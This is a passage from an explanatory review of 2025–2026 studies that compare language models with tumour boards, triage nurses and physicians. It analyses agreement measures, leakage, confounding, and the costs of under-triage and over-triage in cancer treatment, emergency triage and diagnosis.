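One way around this problem is to score the model and the board against the same outside standard. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 patients at a German hospital who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. A surgical oncologist worked out what treatment, if any, the German national guidelines recommended for each patient after the operation. GPT-5.4 Thinking had the guidelines available and answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

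The model fully matched the guideline in 21 of the 30 cases, and so did the board. Both matched it in 17 cases, only the model in four, only the board in another four, and neither in five. In an ordinary concordance study, the four cases where only the model matched the guideline would have counted as errors by the model.

The equal scores don't show that the model was as good as the board. With 30 patients, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The model also had access to the guideline documents, so the test partly measured whether it could find and apply a passage. And a board may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, for example when a patient is too frail for more chemotherapy. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* makes the same point about lung cancer, where a decision can follow the guideline without being appropriate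 for the individual patient.

Krollmann and colleagues also report kappas, but these are identical to the plain percentages (eight matches in 14 women appear as a kappa of 0.57), so they don't correct for chance. The researchers argue that chance agreement is close to zero because there are so many possible treatments. That would be reasonable if the treatments were equally common, but many of these decisions are between chemotherapy and no chemotherapy, and a model can often guess right between two options.

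Another approach is to accept more than one right answer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, had 20 senior physicians from 15 institutions write six rules for each of 40 difficult cases. Of the 240 rules, 139 describe something acceptable and 101 describe something acceptable only under stated conditions. An answer earns points for each requirement it meets, so two different plans can both score well. The physicians wrote the rules without seeing any model's output, which is a strength. But some of the co-authors work for the company behind the system being tested, and a plan that covers all the listed points could still lead to a bad outcome.

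A model could also be compared with the treatment patients actually receive, which doesn't always match the board's recommendation. *Breast Cancer Multi‐Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource‐Constrained System* followed 556 patients and found that 88% received the primary treatment their board had recommended. In *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons’ Initial Recommendations to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*, which covers 216 patients with various cancers at another hospital, the figure was 100%. When the treatment differs from the recommendation, even a model that predicts the board perfectly leaves out whatever changed the plan afterwards, such as the dementia of Mrs Keller's husband.

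### What the case summary gives away

A case summary can settle difficult questions before the model receives it. The Dutch lung cancer boards received the scans themselves, and on average two boards agreed on the overall stage in only 63.5% of cases. Disagreement about the stage led to disagreement about treatment. The German case descriptions stated the stage. This removes less of the difficulty after an operation, when a pathologist has examined the tumour, but the model still skips a step on which boards often disagree.

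A summary can also leave out the fact that matters most. *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* reports on a meeting at which 52 Danish specialists, grouped with their usual colleagues, discussed 15 difficult cases. The groups agreed completely on stage, aim and treatment in only three. They differed over treatment mainly because the case descriptions included too little about how fit the patients were. In the German study, the records listed other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients. A clinician who notices such a gap can ring the ward, but a model has to work without the information or indicate that more is needed.

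The opposite problem is leakage, in which the summary contains clues to the decision the model is supposed to make. Suppose a researcher wrote up Mrs Keller's case a year later from her full record. The summary might mention a heart ultrasound "before HER2 treatment", which was ordered only after the board had met. A model that then recommended HER2-blocking drugs would match the board, but the summary would have given it the answer. Leaving out the board's conclusion isn't enough to prevent this, because later letters, test requests and appointments all reflect it. The melanoma prompt that listed a patient's previous operations may have had this flaw.

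Jo and colleagues were more careful. They took their summaries from documents that staff had prepared before the meeting and changed only the format. Krollmann and colleagues assembled theirs after the meeting from health records and the board's documentation, which makes leakage harder to rule out, though there is no sign that it affected their results. A researcher could test for leakage by deleting the tumour findings from each summary and having the model predict the board's decision. If the predictions were still accurate, something else in the text would be revealing the decision.

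A fluent explanation does not show that a model's recommendation is right. Jo and colleagues examined the reasons that models gave in four selected cases, two in which the recommendation matched the board's and two in which it didn't, and the explanations were equally fluent in both pairs. They advise checking every stated fact against the original reports and ignoring how convincing the argument sounds.

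### Harmless and dangerous disagreements

An agreement rate gives every mismatch the same weight. In the South Korean study, Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment. If the board recommended immediate surgery and the model recommended chemotherapy followed by surgery, the model was counted as disagreeing, just as it would have been if it had recommended no surgery at all.

Krollmann and colleagues separated minor mismatches from differences in the main treatment. Of the 90 individual answers in their main analysis, 23 departed from the guideline. Nine of these were minor, such as a different type of drug regimen or length of treatment. The other 14 differed in the main treatment: six recommended too much, six too little, and two gave no definite recommendation. The most common problem was recommending chemotherapy when the guideline allowed monitoring instead. Four answers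 left out chemotherapy for patients at higher risk, which is probably the more serious mistake. The overall agreement rate of 74% does not show the type or seriousness of these mismatches.

Broad categories create the reverse problem, because they can count different plans as matches. The study of 216 patients compared each surgeon's initial plan with the board's final one. The surgeons and the board agreed almost perfectly on whether to aim for a cure or for palliation, with a kappa of 0.89. Yet the board replaced the surgeon's plan in 25.0% of cases and added to it in another 38.4%. A model scored only on the aim of treatment could therefore look nearly perfect without suggesting any of the changes a board makes to a surgeon's plan.

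Weighted kappa is a partial remedy. It assigns a penalty to each kind of disagreement, adds up the penalties, and compares the total with the one expected by chance. This works well for triage, where level 2 is closer to level 3 than to level 5. Cancer treatments have no natural order, so somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a curable tumour than to give unnecessary chemotherapy, and patients may disagree about that.

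### Agreement and survival

In principle, survival could show whether the models or the physicians chose the better treatment. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, used a national registry of 13,614 South Korean patients diagnosed with this liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 the patients' data and the guidelines in force at the time, and asked for one treatment per patient. They compared the answers with the treatment each patient had received, not with a board's recommendation. ChatGPT-4o's answer matched that treatment in 31.1% of cases, Gemini 2.0's in 32.7% and Claude 3.5's in 26.8%.

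The researchers also examined whether patients whose treatment matched a model's advice had lived longer, and the result depended on the stage of the cancer. Among patients with early cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation died at a rate about 26% lower than the others (hazard ratio 0.743). In intermediate disease there was no clear difference. In advanced disease, the matched patients died at a rate 65% higher (hazard ratio 1.650). The results for Gemini and Claude showed the same contrast between early and advanced cancer.

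The condition of a patient's liver can affect both which treatment doctors choose and how long the patient lives, so differences in survival don't show that the models gave good advice on early cancer and bad advice on advanced cancer. In a hypothetical case, a model recommends surgery for two patients with identical early tumours. One has a healthy liver and gets the operation, so her treatment matches the recommendation. The other has a badly scarred liver, so his doctors instead choose chemoembolisation, a procedure that delivers chemotherapy into the tumour's blood supply and then blocks it, and his treatment doesn't match. She will probably live longer, partly because of her liver. The model's advice can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both patients.

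This is confounding, because the patient's health influenced both the choice of treatment and the length of survival. The registry data fit this explanation closely. Among patients with early cancer, those whose treatment did not match ChatGPT's advice were older and had poorer liver function. ChatGPT had recommended surgery for 843 early-stage patients who received chemoembolisation instead. The pattern was reversed in advanced cancer, where the unmatched patients had better liver function and only 23.7% of them had cancer that had spread beyond the liver, compared with 62.4% of the matched patients. For advanced cancer, the models tended to recommend drugs or supportive care, while doctors often tried chemoembolisation in patients whose livers could tolerate it.

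Yang and colleagues tried several statistical corrections, including one that weighted patients so that the matched and unmatched groups looked alike on everything the registry recorded. The difference in survival shrank but remained. For early cancer, the hazard ratio for ChatGPT rose from 0.626 without correction to 0.743 with a standard adjustment and 0.847 with weighting. For advanced cancer, it fell from 2.271 to 1.650 and then 1.513. The estimates moved closer to 1 as the corrections accounted for more differences between patients, which suggests that some of the remaining difference is also due to confounding. Doctors would have considered where in the liver the tumour lay, whether a surgeon could have removed it, how well the patient would have tolerated complications and what the patient wanted, but the registry recorded none of these.

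Yang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between patients, rather than the quality of the models, probably explain the survival results. They still conclude that models lack the awareness of context needed for complex cases. Their better evidence is a separate analysis of which facts best predicted each recommendation. After cancer stage, the doctors' choices depended most on platelet count and blood clotting, which both reflect the state of the liver. The models' choices depended more on the size and number of tumours and on whether they had invaded a major vein. This difference may be partly because the researchers told the models to follow guidelines.

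### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, an earlier cancer decision-support system, went on sale in 2015. In *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 studies that compared decision-support systems with tumour boards or similar standards, and 23 of them were about Watson. Some of the Watson studies reported agreement above 90%.

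Agreement rates depended heavily on what counted as a match. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and researchers usually accepted either of the first two. Because Watson could list several acceptable treatments, it had several chances to match the board's choice. In one breast cancer study, agreement was about 93%, but only 62% of the board's choices were "recommended" and the other 31% were "for consideration". In a stomach cancer study, agreement was 41.5% when only "recommended" treatments counted and 87.5% when those "for consideration" counted too.

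In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson. IBM later withdrew the product. The published agreement rates could still have been accurate, because a system can agree with a board in nine cases out of ten and recommend something dangerous in the tenth. Studies that only count matches cannot distinguish a dangerous recommendation from a harmless variation.

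Agreement also doesn't show that a system is useful. If the system recommends what the board was going to do anyway, the patient's treatment doesn't change. The system can improve treatment only when it differs from the board and is right. Oehring and colleagues describe a breast cancer study of 1,977 patients in which doctors changed their decision in only 5% of cases after seeing Watson's options. Whether those changes helped or harmed the patients matters far more than the agreement in the other 95%.

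### What concordance studies are good for

Concordance studies are still useful. They are cheap and put no patient at risk, since they need only old cases, a model and someone to compare the answers. They can also expose gross failures before a model is used in a clinic. Simple comparisons showed that MedGemma recommended chemotherapy for most of the patients whom a colorectal board preferred to monitor, and that Llama missed every patient who needed chemotherapy before pancreatic surgery. A hospital can repeat the same test whenever a company updates its model, as Jo and colleagues recommend.

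Failing an agreement test is stronger evidence that a model is unfit for clinical use than passing is that it is fit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of fit models would pass a test on routine cases, but 50% of unfit models would pass too, because routine cases are easy and one treatment dominates. If a hospital initially gives a model a 50% chance of being fit, a pass should raise that estimate to about 66%, and a fail should lower it to about 9%.

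## Can models triage emergency patients as well as clinicians do?

General-purpose language models have so far agreed only moderately with the clinicians who triaged the same patients. The best credible result comes from a small study in Hong Kong, where a model that could look up local guidelines and past cases agreed with expert nurses about as well as the nurses agreed with each other. These studies used written records of patients whom a clinician had already questioned and examined, so they tested only part of triage. Diagnosing emergency patients is a different task, and the next section discusses a study of it in *Science*.

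### Agreement with the level given on arrival

At a university hospital in Thessaloniki, 25 emergency physicians triage arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared the levels assigned by seven models with the physicians' levels for 39,375 of these patients. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness the physician had recorded.

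| Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Average difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | 0.22 levels more urgent |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | 0.38 levels more urgent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | 0.46 levels more urgent |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | 0.67 levels more urgent |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | 0.74 levels more urgent |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | 0.26 levels more urgent |
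| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | 0.15 levels more urgent |

These detailed results don't match the paper's abstract, which gives a top accuracy of 61.7% and puts Claude level with DeepSeek. In either version, every model's kappa is far below 0.80, the level above which Nedos and colleagues call agreement strong. DeepSeek also gave no usable answer for 3,794 patients, whom the table leaves out. If these counted as misses, DeepSeek's exact agreement would be about 54%.

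DeepSeek's 59.4% measures how often it agreed with the Thessaloniki physicians. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a similar figure for triage staff, 59%, but that measures how often they were correct. If the Thessaloniki physicians were also correct only 59% of the time, a perfect model would have agreed with them in only 59% of cases. They may well have done better, since they train in the index every year, but the study can't show whether they did.

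GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average difference from the physicians but the worst kappa. An average difference can be near zero despite many errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. When Nedos and colleagues asked the models which patients needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those whom the physicians admitted. Claude identified about 75% of them and correctly classified about 76% of the other patients as not needing admission.

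Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tested a simpler task, deciding which of two children was sicker. From 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in California, they paired children with different triage levels and gave GPT-5-mini parts of the doctor's notes on both. The model chose the child with the more urgent level in 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It was right for 96% of pairs with a level 1 and a level 5 child, but for only 65% of pairs with a level 3 and a level 4 child. Pairs of the second kind made up half of the total, and most children who come to these hospitals are at level 3 or 4.

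GPT-5-mini also favoured younger children. It chose correctly 89% of the time when an infant was sicker than a teenager, but 52% of the time when the teenager was sicker, hardly better than chance. Earlier research found that triage staff also favour younger children, so the labels probably already favoured infants, and the model favoured them more strongly.

### Three reference standards

Triage studies compare a model's answer with the triage level that staff assigned on arrival, the judgement of experts who reviewed the case afterwards, or what later happened to the patient. The same answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

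Suppose the nurse had left Mr Duarte, the man with a cough and a fast pulse, at level 3, a panel later put him at level 2, and he went home the same evening with tablets. A model that rated him level 2 would have been right according to the panel but would have over-triaged him according to the nurse's label. It would also have over-triaged him in a study that counts hospital admission as the sign of an urgent case, because he was not admitted.

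Triage labels assigned on arrival are easy to collect in bulk, but they include the staff's mistakes. Experts have more time than a triage nurse, though they don't always agree with each other. Outcomes depend less on anyone's opinion of urgency, but treatment changes them, and a longer hospital stay doesn't always mean a case was more urgent. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once and may be home by evening, while a frail man who lives alone may spend a week on a ward for something that could have waited hours.

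Narang and colleagues checked their model against outcomes as well as triage labels. In pairs of children where only one was later admitted, the staff's triage levels identified that child 91% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-5-mini. The model did at least as well as the staff at predicting longer stays in intensive care and death within 30 days. They point out that admission partly reflects each hospital's habits, which a general-purpose model has no information about. But the model also had an advantage, because it used doctors' notes written later in the visit than the nurses' triage.

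The Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), applied two standards to the same patients. It tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 triage notes, first with only a table of triage definitions and then with retrieval augmentation. In the retrieval version, the model summarises the note, selects up to two sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, and finds similar patients among 3,000 past cases. It then proposes one triage level from the general definitions, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases, and reconciles them.

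Two nurses with more than ten years' emergency experience set the correct triage levels without seeing the levels originally assigned, and a third settled their disagreements. DeepSeek-V3 matched the correct levels in 54.2% of cases without retrieval and 80.2% with it. Its weighted kappa rose from 0.801 to 0.902, slightly above the 0.887 between the first two nurses. That comparison slightly favours the model, because a consensus is usually easier to match than one nurse's opinion.

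Wong and Wong then looked at what happened to the 226 patients who stayed to be seen. They classed 130 as high-risk because these patients had life-threatening signs, died, or needed admission or substantial treatment such as intravenous drugs.

| | Nurses on duty | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients rated level 1, 2 or 3 (of 130) | 117 | 122 | 124 |
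| Low-risk patients rated level 4 or 5 (of 96) | 78 | 66 | 77 |

Retrieval raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the expert nurses' triage levels from mediocre to good, mainly by stopping the model from rating low-risk patients too high. It made little difference to how well the model found high-risk patients, and even without retrieval the model found more of them than the nurses on duty did. The retrieval version's lead over those nurses is statistically significant, but it amounts to seven patients at one hospital, and the nurses were working in a busy department.

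The highest agreement with experts on real patients comes from a study in Lille, but that figure is probably an error. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on recorded conversations between nurses and patients. The first fed simple numerical summaries of the text into a small neural network. The second combined a set of decision trees with FlauBERT, a small French language model that cannot write answers as ChatGPT does. The third learned to represent patients and triage levels in the same numerical space, so that each patient lay close to the right level. Three senior physicians set the correct levels, though they initially disagreed on 23.6% of cases.

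The FlauBERT system reportedly matched the physicians in 90.0% of cases, with 4.6% under-triage and 5.4% over-triage, while the nurses matched them in only 30.3%. But in the training curves, it scores 100% on the patients it learned from and about 50% on new ones. Since 80% of the patients were in the training set, its score on all patients combined would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, which is exactly 90%. Lansiaux and colleagues state that they report results for new patients, but their figures for the most urgent cases cover all 90 such patients in the study, only about 19 of whom were in the test group. On new patients, the simplest system did best, at about 72%.

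The nurses' low score is also doubtful, because the paper gives conflicting figures. It puts 49.8% of the nurses' ratings within one level of the physicians', which would mean about half were further off, but elsewhere only 47 of the 657 cases differ by more than one level. The sample also covered less than 1% of the department's visits, was recorded by fewer than ten volunteer nurses, and included only four patients at the most urgent level.

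### Which way the errors go

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department and 100 of them are urgent. Model A misses 10 urgent patients and over-triages 90 others. Model B misses 50 and over-triages 50. Each makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate, but B leaves 40 more urgent patients waiting. A program that rated nobody as urgent would also be 90% accurate.

Two Google models came close to this example in a South Korean study. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 1,057 real conversations between triage nurses and patients at three hospitals. The study excluded patients at the two most urgent levels because asking them for consent could have delayed their treatment. The models had to separate level 3, which counted as urgent, from levels 4 and 5.

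Gemini 2.5 Flash was 73.8% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.0%. The published rates imply that Flash missed 244 of the 761 urgent patients and over-triaged 33 of the other 296, while Pro missed 69 and over-triaged 227. Rating every patient as urgent would also have been 72.0% accurate, so Pro's accuracy alone is not evidence of skill.

The wording of the prompt can shift the balance between under-triage and over-triage. Lee and colleagues' second prompt gave three worked examples and told the models to avoid under-triage when in doubt. Flash's accuracy barely changed, at 73.5%, so a hospital monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed the shift in its errors. Its other published score implies that it now missed roughly 80 urgent patients instead of 244, and over-triaged roughly 200 instead of 33.

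Some of the apparent over-triage may have been correct. When emergency physicians reviewed 50 of the Korean cases, they disagreed with the nurse in four, and each time they thought the patient needed a more urgent level.

Weighted kappa takes account of the size of an error but not its direction. In the version that most triage studies use, the penalty is 1 for an error of one level, 4 for two levels and 9 for three. This probably explains why Gemini's kappa in Thessaloniki was so much higher than GPT-5 Instant's, although their exact agreement differed by less than four percentage points. But rating a level 2 patient as level 3 carries the same penalty as rating a level 3 patient as level 2.

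For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes about urological problems such as a twisted testicle or a blocked, infected kidney. They put each one to six current models three times, in Chinese. Urologists had decided whether the patient in each vignette should go to an emergency department, see a doctor as an outpatient or stay at home.

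| Model | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 94.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.934 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 91.3% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 0.933 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 88.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 0.912 |
| Ant Afu (AQ) | 88.7% | 2.7% | 8.7% | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.837 |

Kimi and AQ were equally accurate, but Kimi under-triaged more than twice as often. Kimi nevertheless has the slightly higher kappa.

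These scores are much better than those from Thessaloniki. The models are newer, but the task was also easier, with three levels instead of five, a single specialty and tidy descriptions. With 50 vignettes, no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. No nurse or physician took the same test, so the results can't show how the models compare with clinicians.

Most mistakes were about whether a patient could stay at home or should see a doctor at some point. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised all 25 emergencies every time. Claude missed three of them at least once each, including a man with diabetes who had swelling and numbness between the legs and a slight fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, an infection that destroys tissue quickly and needs surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to his diabetes and suggested a clinic appointment that day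 or the next.

A model can have a very high kappa and still frequently under-triage high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on the kind of respiratory questions that patients ask. Grok 4.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.84 and under-triaged 13.3% of all cases, but 22% of the high-risk ones. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of the high-risk ones. The two models had similar over-triage rates, at 7.3% and 5.3% respectively.

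Another option is to penalise each kind of error differently. Wong and Wong gave 5 points for placing a patient with a life-threatening course in the non-urgent group, 2 for placing any other high-risk patient there, and 1 for rating a low-risk patient level 3 or higher. None of the systems made the 5-point error. The nurses on duty received 44 penalty points, DeepSeek-V3 alone 46, and DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval 31.

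However, the ranking depends on the penalties. If the penalty for missing a high-risk patient were 3 points instead of 2, the nurses would have 57 points and DeepSeek-V3 alone would have 54, so the model would move ahead of them. The version with retrieval would still be best, with 37, although its lead over the nurses was small enough to be due to chance. Before seeing the results, a department should decide how many unnecessary priority ratings it would accept to avoid missing one high-risk patient.

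### What over-triage costs

Over-triage is usually safe for the patient who gets seen early, but it makes the patients behind them wait longer. At the Hong Kong hospital, urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent ones about 240. The urgent wait is short only because most patients are not in that queue.

The expert nurses put 46 of the 236 Hong Kong patients in the two levels that staff see without delay. DeepSeek-V3 on its own put 86 there, including all 46 the nurses chose, so a study that counted only missed cases would have shown no errors. But a department with enough doctors to see 46 patients immediately can't see 86 immediately, so the sickest would have to compete for doctors with 40 people who could have waited.

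Wong and Wong grouped the triage levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, and found that retrieval reduced over-triage from 28.8% of patients to 12.7%. Under-triage went from 1.7% to 1.3%, or from four patients to three. The published figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 alone rated four urgent cases as non-urgent, while the version with retrieval rated three immediate cases as urgent. Which error is worse depends on how quickly those three patients would have deteriorated.

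### What a written record leaves out

A text-only model can't see what a nurse sees, and one result from Thessaloniki suggests how much that can matter. The models there also had to choose where to send each patient. Claude, the best of them at this, scored 0.872 for eye problems, on a measure where 1 is perfect, but 0.185 for the room that takes the most critically ill patients. An eye complaint is nearly enough to identify the right clinic, whereas the need for resuscitation may show mainly in how the patient looks or in a vital sign that nobody wrote down.

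Recorded conversations restore some of this detail, but they also reflect the nurse's skill in choosing questions. In one of the Korean conversations, a patient reports blood in the stool. The nurse asks how often it has happened, what medicines the patient takes and whether there is any dizziness or shortness of breath. A model that reads the transcript doesn't have to generate those questions.

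Synthetic conversations can reveal the correct triage level. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 recognised 94.5% of high-urgency cases when given a conversation alongside the vital signs. GPT-4.1 had written those conversations from instructions that included the correct triage level and how a patient at that level should behave. Level 1 patients were to be barely responsive, and level 5 patients were to be mainly seeking reassurance. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been recovering a label that GPT-4.1 had written into the text, a particularly direct form of leakage.

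Patients' conditions also change while they wait. A nurse may notice that a man who was talking an hour ago is now slumped in his chair, and move him up the queue. The studies described here tested single ratings, each based on one set of information. Narang and colleagues suggest that a model could keep re-ranking everyone in the waiting room as new vital signs come in, which might be more useful than a second opinion on arrival. They did not test this. Their study used pairs of children drawn at random from 11 years of visits, so the two in each pair had almost certainly never waited together.

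For the same reason, the studies don't measure how one patient's rating affects other patients. Each study scores patients separately, as if a level 2 rating would delay others equally on a quiet morning and on a Saturday night with two doctors off sick. Ten of the 236 patients in Hong Kong left before anyone saw them. Wong and Wong had no outcomes for them and excluded them from that part of the analysis, although long waits are a common reason for leaving. Researchers could at least simulate a real day's arrivals using a model's ratings and estimate how long each patient would have waited.

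### Advice given directly to the public

People who ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital have no nurse to take their pulse or overrule the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an independent test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They varied 60 vignettes in 16 ways and compared the 960 responses with urgency levels set by three physicians, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but told some patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up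 of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. When a friend or relative in the vignette played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, as Cai and colleagues note. OpenAI said in a news release quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026) that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but that doesn't show whether people can rely on it when deciding to seek care. A spokesperson also said that it should direct users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, according to Latest News Todays' *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, but in the test it sometimes failed to do so. Results with real users could be worse. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but did much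 worse when members of the public supplied the information, partly because they left things out.

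## What does it mean that a model outperformed physicians?

In three prominent 2026 studies, researchers reported that an AI system had diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians. The systems were OpenAI's o1, tested on emergency patients in Boston; a Microsoft system that orders its own tests; and MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated patient record. The results are good evidence that these systems can name a diagnosis from text, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a physician's work. The size of the advantage also depends on which physicians took part and what help they had.

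### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior hospital doctors), o1 and the older GPT-4o listed up to five possible diagnoses for each patient at three points: triage, the first assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The physicians and models worked only from text.

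Two other attending physicians graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 means that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| First assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
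| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information, and the differences were significant only at the first two time points. By admission, o1 was two patients ahead of Physician 1, who was seven ahead of Physician 2. A different pair of physicians could easily have matched the model at that point.

The graders didn't know who had written each list. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked. It mostly did, but the first grader guessed correctly for 15.2% of the lists and wrongly for only about 1%, which leaves a little room for bias. The two graders gave the same score 54% of the time. Their kappa of 0.51 is only moderate agreement, though much higher than the 0.17 between the specialists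 who graded the Croatian lung cancer board.

### Five experiments on written cases

The other experiments used o1-preview, an early version of the model, and written cases. The largest set was 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), in which an expert works through a puzzling case. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of the cases and ranked it first in 52%. For 136 of these cases, the model also chose which test to do next, and graders judged its choice correct in 87.5%.

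Another experiment graded answers to 20 teaching cases on a ten-point scale for how well they set out their reasoning. The model got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents, who are still in specialist training.

The widest gap was in management, meaning what to do for the patient next. Five vignettes based on real cases each came with a series of questions, and 25 physician experts helped develop the marking scheme. The model's median score was 89% of the available points, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Physicians who could also consult GPT-4 scored 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone. The next section covers this puzzling result along with the trials of assisted physicians.

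The 55-point gap is large, but it comes from only five cases. The comparison was also indirect, because the physicians had answered the questions in an earlier study and the two new graders scored only o1-preview's answers. Awarding a point for each correct step can also favour long answers. A physician who writes "admit, start antibiotics" may intend everything that the model spells out in a page, but score far fewer points.

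The model's advantage was less clear in the remaining two experiments. On six difficult diagnostic cases, its median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but the estimated difference of 20.2 points had a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The model did about as well as GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test, while 553 practitioners gave much more varied estimates.

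Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. That claim is too strong given the confidence interval, and in the teaching cases the model was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had made a stronger claim in the title of their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but they dropped the word "superhuman" from the journal version.

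### Systems that order their own tests

In the o1 experiments on emergency patients, clinicians had already chosen the questions and tests, but Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has to choose them itself. Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that it uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to coordinate the work. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, updates its working diagnoses from the results, and orders more tests if needed.

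Microsoft's researchers published the peer-reviewed study, conducted entirely in simulation, in *Science* in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), the system was right in 83.2% of 304 *NEJM* cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency encounters, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

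A system that ordered every test would find more diagnoses, so the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) also estimates the cost of each work-up. OpenAI's o3 alone reached 78.6% accuracy at an estimated cost of $7,850. With the orchestrator, it reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for about three times as much ($7,184).

A team at TU Dresden developed MIRA and published its study in *Nature* in June 2026. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA has eleven tools with more than 85,000 options between them. Besides diagnosing, it can take a history, order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs, plan surgery and admit the patient, according to the article. A second AI agent plays the patient and reveals only what the real record contains.

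The researchers tested MIRA on more than 500 emergency cases, covering eight diseases, from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Its diagnosis matched the documented one in 88.9% of them. On the 311 cases that physicians also worked through, MIRA scored 87.8%, four experienced specialists 78.1%, and a mixed group of residents and specialists 71.1%.

### Which physicians, and with what help?

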